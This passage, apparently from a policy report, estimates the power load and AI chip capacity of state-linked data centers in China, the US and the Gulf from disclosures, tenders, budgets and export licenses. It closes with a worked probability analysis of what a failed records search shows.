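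China Unicom's numbers don't match either. According to the AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *China Unicom Slashes Spending, Pivots Harder to AI* (2026), the company has completed seven 100 MW AI parks. If their 700 MW of IT capacity were filled with H100s, it would provide more than 470 EFLOPS, ten times what the company reports. The parks may be mostly empty, or full of customers' chips that China Unicom doesn't count, or 100 MW may be their planned size.

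China Telecom reports 46 EFLOPS of its own computing capacity and 91 EFLOPS of "accessed" capacity, which apparently includes computers that belong to others. Anyone who adds the 91 EFLOPS to other companies' totals may count the same chips twice.

Merged accounts obscure China Mobile's data-center load more than state ownership does. The company evidently has the missing figures, because its report describes an internal platform that tracks energy use separately for data centers, equipment rooms, base stations and offices. A verifier with a right to see that platform would not need to calculate them.

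### What green-power purchases add

Chinese companies can buy green electricity through power exchanges or buy certificates separately. China Telecom obtained 4.2 TWh through these two routes in 2025, and China Mobile bought 5.5 TWh. Neither company breaks down its total by site.

Growth in green power purchases is a poor guide to load. China Mobile's purchases rose 22-fold, from 0.16 TWh in 2023 to 3.5 TWh in 2024, while its electricity use rose by 3 percent. The increase is probably due to government pressure on data centers to use green power. China Telecom also has some reason to report its purchases for prestige, since it mentions its place on a list of the top 100 Chinese buyers of green power.

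Individual projects are more useful. In Ningxia, in northwest China, China Mobile is connecting solar power directly to a data center. It expects the project to supply nearly 1 TWh a year and raise the site's share of green electricity to nearly 100 percent. That suggests a planned average load of roughly 110 MW. This is only a forecast, but it applies to a specific site and operator.

A state body that buys no green power leaves nothing of this kind.

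### Computing hubs and military research in China

Ningxia is one of China's eight national computing hubs. The authorities collect energy reports from large users there but do not publish them by site. Outside estimators get rack counts, computing capacity in EFLOPS and green-power targets, often for a whole region, and have to guess how much of the capacity is running.

The state owns China's large grid companies, and a data center's supply contract does not normally go through a public case like Meta's in Louisiana. National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal a single site. China Information News (2026) reports that the country used 10,368 TWh in 2025, up 5 percent. A 1 GW site running all year would account for less than a tenth of a percent of that total and about 2 percent of the year's growth.

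Military research bodies also have a legal exemption from disclosure and a motive for secrecy, though the motive varies over time. China's National University of Defense Technology, which is part of the armed forces, built the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. Its power draw of 17.8 MW, or about 24 MW with cooling, was public from 2013. The builders had submitted it to TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, and it came first. In 2015 the US restricted exports to the university, and Chinese centers later stopped submitting their fastest machines.

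A similar US case is still public. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, does classified work on nuclear weapons, yet TOP500 lists its power as about 30 MW. An operator can thus keep a computer's work secret while disclosing how much electricity it uses. But an operator that publishes for prestige can stop whenever it values secrecy more.

### The NSA's data center in Utah

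The US National Security Agency (NSA) data center at Bluffdale, Utah, is probably the best-documented intelligence data center. WJCT (2013) gave the site's power requirement as 65 MW and reported that the NSA would not disclose the number of servers or how much data they could hold.

That number had been in the local news since the site was only a proposal. KSL's *Concerns raised over power costs for NSA center* reported it while covering whether Utah's electricity customers would pay for the new demand. The story quoted a construction company executive and a ratepayer advocate, and gave the position of the utility, Rocky Mountain Power, a private company under state regulation. The NSA had no investors to satisfy, but residents were concerned about their own costs because it was going to be one of the largest power users in the state.

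Nearly every later account repeats the 65 MW figure, so ten sources that agree on it may all rely on a single original source. Baxtel's *NSA Utah Data Center* describes the figure as constant use.

As a measure of load, 65 MW is probably too high for the early years. TweakTown, summarizing a 2013 Wall Street Journal article, puts the electricity bill at over $1 million a month. At an assumed $50 per MWh:

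$1,000,000 ÷ $50 = 20,000 MWh a month, an average of about 27 MW

At about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the NSA's Utah Data Center at 65 MW all month would have cost about $2.4 million. A monthly bill somewhat over $1 million would mean an average load somewhat above 27 MW. The Wall Street Journal also described electrical faults that were destroying equipment, so the site was not yet running normally. Water records also suggest that the load was low. The city of Bluffdale released them in 2014, after the Salt Lake Tribune appealed to a state committee, and they showed far lower use than planners had forecast.

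None of this shows the current load. The building could have filled up since, and its computers have presumably been replaced. With a PUE of 1.2, 65 MW would support about 26,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, though nothing public indicates that the NSA uses the site for AI.

A new site of this size might also attract less attention from regulators than a commercial campus. Hiatt's *Data Center Growth* gives 100 MW as the threshold in Utah's 2025 law on large electricity customers.

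### Totals, exemptions and shared buildings in the US

The Department of Defense's annual report to Congress on energy at its bases covers very roughly 30 TWh of electricity use a year. At full power all year, the Utah site would use 0.57 TWh, about 2 percent of that. The report breaks energy use down by military service and agency, not by building, so an agency's figure would combine its data centers with its offices and everything else it runs.

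US federal law lets an agency exclude a building from its energy-saving targets when national security makes them impractical, but the agency has to list the buildings it excludes, so an estimator may at least learn that a building exists. Presidential orders on federal sustainability have gone further, letting the director of national intelligence exempt intelligence facilities altogether, and these exemptions may leave no record for an estimator to find.

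In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease about 3,100 acres at five bases for data centers. If a company builds there and pays for its own power, the electricity should be counted in the company's total, not the base's. Being on a base doesn't by itself make a data center military, and its chips may be included in the commercial figures.

Government work inside commercial clouds is harder to pick out, because company disclosures include its load but don't list it separately. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion since 2022. Microsoft has cloud regions for the Defense Department in Iowa and Virginia, so its published figures for Des Moines and Boydton may include some of that work, though outsiders can't tell how much.

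Government computing at commercial operators could come to use a lot of electricity. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would add nearly 1.3 GW of computing capacity for US government customers, including in its secret and top-secret regions. If that capacity ran at an average of 58 percent, it would draw about 750 MW, roughly a tenth of what all of Amazon's data centers probably drew in 2025. Amazon's location-based emissions ought to include the emissions from this electricity. An agreement that exempted military computing would need a rule for dividing the electricity use of such buildings between military and other computing, since electricity records don't separate the two.

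### State-backed firms in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building AI data centers through companies close to the state. Khazna is the data-center arm of the Abu Dhabi AI group G42, and Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Neither had listed shares at the end of 2025, so they lacked the pressure that makes the Chinese telecom companies publish energy disclosures. Power contracts also provide limited evidence of data-center load. In Abu Dhabi, a state company buys the output of large power plants and supplies the grid, so the contract for a new solar farm names that company rather than a data center.

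What the two firms do announce is planned capacity, and their foreign partners usually announce it with them. Much of the best information comes from those partners:

- **OpenAI** and its partners announced in May 2025 that G42 would build a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 MW due in 2026.
- **Microsoft** announced in November 2025 that it would add 200 MW in the UAE through Khazna. It also disclosed that its latest US export licenses covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.
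- **Nvidia** announced in May 2025 that Humain would install up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips.

An H100 does about 3.2 times as many 8-bit operations as an A100, so Microsoft's license covers about 19,000 H100-equivalents. GB300s with that much computing capacity would need about 17 MW of IT power. That is less than a tenth of the 200 MW that Microsoft announced two days later, so the company must expect further licenses or plan to use much of the space for something else.

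Humain's first 18,000 chips would need about 40 MW, compared with the 500 MW in the headline. In the same month as Microsoft's announcement, the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain. Running 35,000 GB300s at full load takes 78 MW of IT power. For a country that imports its AI chips, the supplier's export license is a better guide to data-center load over the next year or two than the buyer's construction plans.

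Humain's announcements may also overlap. It has announced three 500 MW plans, one each with Nvidia, AMD and Elon Musk's xAI. These total 1,500 MW, but the xAI plan would use Nvidia chips, so it may include some of the same buildings as the Nvidia plan.

Once the sites are running, some of their load should appear in the partners' energy disclosures. If Microsoft's extra 200 MW in the UAE ran at 58 percent of capacity, it would use about 1 TWh a year, a tenth of what the company reported for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in fiscal year 2025. Capacity that Khazna or Humain keeps for its own government would not appear in the partners' disclosures.

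### Tenders, budgets, loans and suppliers

State operators leave records because they buy equipment, spend public money and deal with companies that have their own reporting duties.

Tenders can be specific enough to estimate load. In 2024 China Mobile sought bids for nearly 8,000 AI servers. With the usual eight chips in each, that is about 64,000 chips, which would need roughly 60 to 100 MW of IT power. Military tenders have revealed less. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched thousands of purchasing records that the Chinese military published in 2020 and could identify only 97 individual AI chips. The records showed who was supplying the military but were no use for estimating its computing capacity. A military can also choose not to issue public tenders.

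**Budgets** show that a building exists and roughly what it costs. The NSA's Utah site cost $1.2 billion according to WJCT and $1.7 billion according to Baxtel. At $10 million per MW, a plausible figure for a commercial data center without its servers, those costs imply a capacity of 120 to 170 MW, but the reported requirement was 65 MW. Secure government buildings can cost far more per megawatt, and a published cost may or may not include equipment.

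Company spending figures have a similar weakness. AAP's *China Unicom's Interim Net Profit Showed Short-Term Volatility*, a company press release, reports capital spending of 24.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, with 37 percent going to computing. That share, about 8.9 billion yuan ($1.25 billion), would buy some 40,000 chips at $30,000 each if none of it went on buildings, and more if Chinese chips are cheaper.

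Revenue is a worse guide to data-center load. Assuming a business spends no more on electricity than it earns, revenue sets a ceiling on its load, but the ceiling is too high to be useful. China Telecom earned 34.5 billion yuan from data centers, according to GMT8 Press. At about 0.64 yuan per kWh, the price implied by China Mobile's savings figures, that would be enough to buy 54 TWh, nearly twice what the whole of China Telecom uses.

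Development banks publish detailed assessments of the government data centers they finance, but the governments with the largest AI programs seldom need such loans. A sovereign wealth fund that sells bonds abroad has to publish a prospectus, but it may include only a few lines about a data-center company.

Suppliers' records are probably the most useful evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared data centers need. This works best for the Gulf, which imports its chips, and less well for China, which makes a growing share of its own.

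All of these substitutes are better at showing that an operator is buying or building something than at measuring what it runs. Even with a tender, a budget line and an export license for the same site, an estimate of its load may be off by a factor of two or more.

### Why a missing record is weak evidence

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an operator has a large undeclared data center, then searches the public records and finds nothing. How much this should lower the verifier's estimate depends on how likely such a site was to leave a record. The table works through 1,000 such cases, using made-up but plausible probabilities.

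| | Company that normally reports | Military body |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a site leaves a public record | 90% | 10% |
| Cases with a site and no record | 20 | 180 |
| Cases with no site and no record | 800 | 800 |
| Chance of a site after finding nothing | 2.4% | 18% |

The failed search cuts the probability from 20 percent to 2.4 percent for the company but only to 18 percent for the military body, where searching is hardly worth the effort.

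Searching more kinds of records helps if they are independent. If five kinds each had a 20 percent chance of revealing a site, finding nothing in any of them would lower the probability that a site exists to about 8 percent. A secret program's records are unlikely to be independent, because the same decision that keeps a site out of the energy report may also keep it out of the published budget and the public tenders. If all five succeed or fail together, the probability only falls to 17 percent.

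Finding a record is much stronger evidence than finding none. If 10 percent of operators with an undeclared site would produce a real record, and only 1 percent of those without one would produce a misleading record, then finding a record raises the probability of an undeclared site from 20 percent to about 71 percent. It therefore makes sense to keep searching state operators' records, even though finding nothing provides almost no reassurance.

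It is hard to know whether the right figure is 10 percent or 50 percent. A verifier who counted how many known military data centers appear in public records would get too high a count and be too easily reassured, because most of those sites, including Bluffdale, are known through reporters' discoveries.
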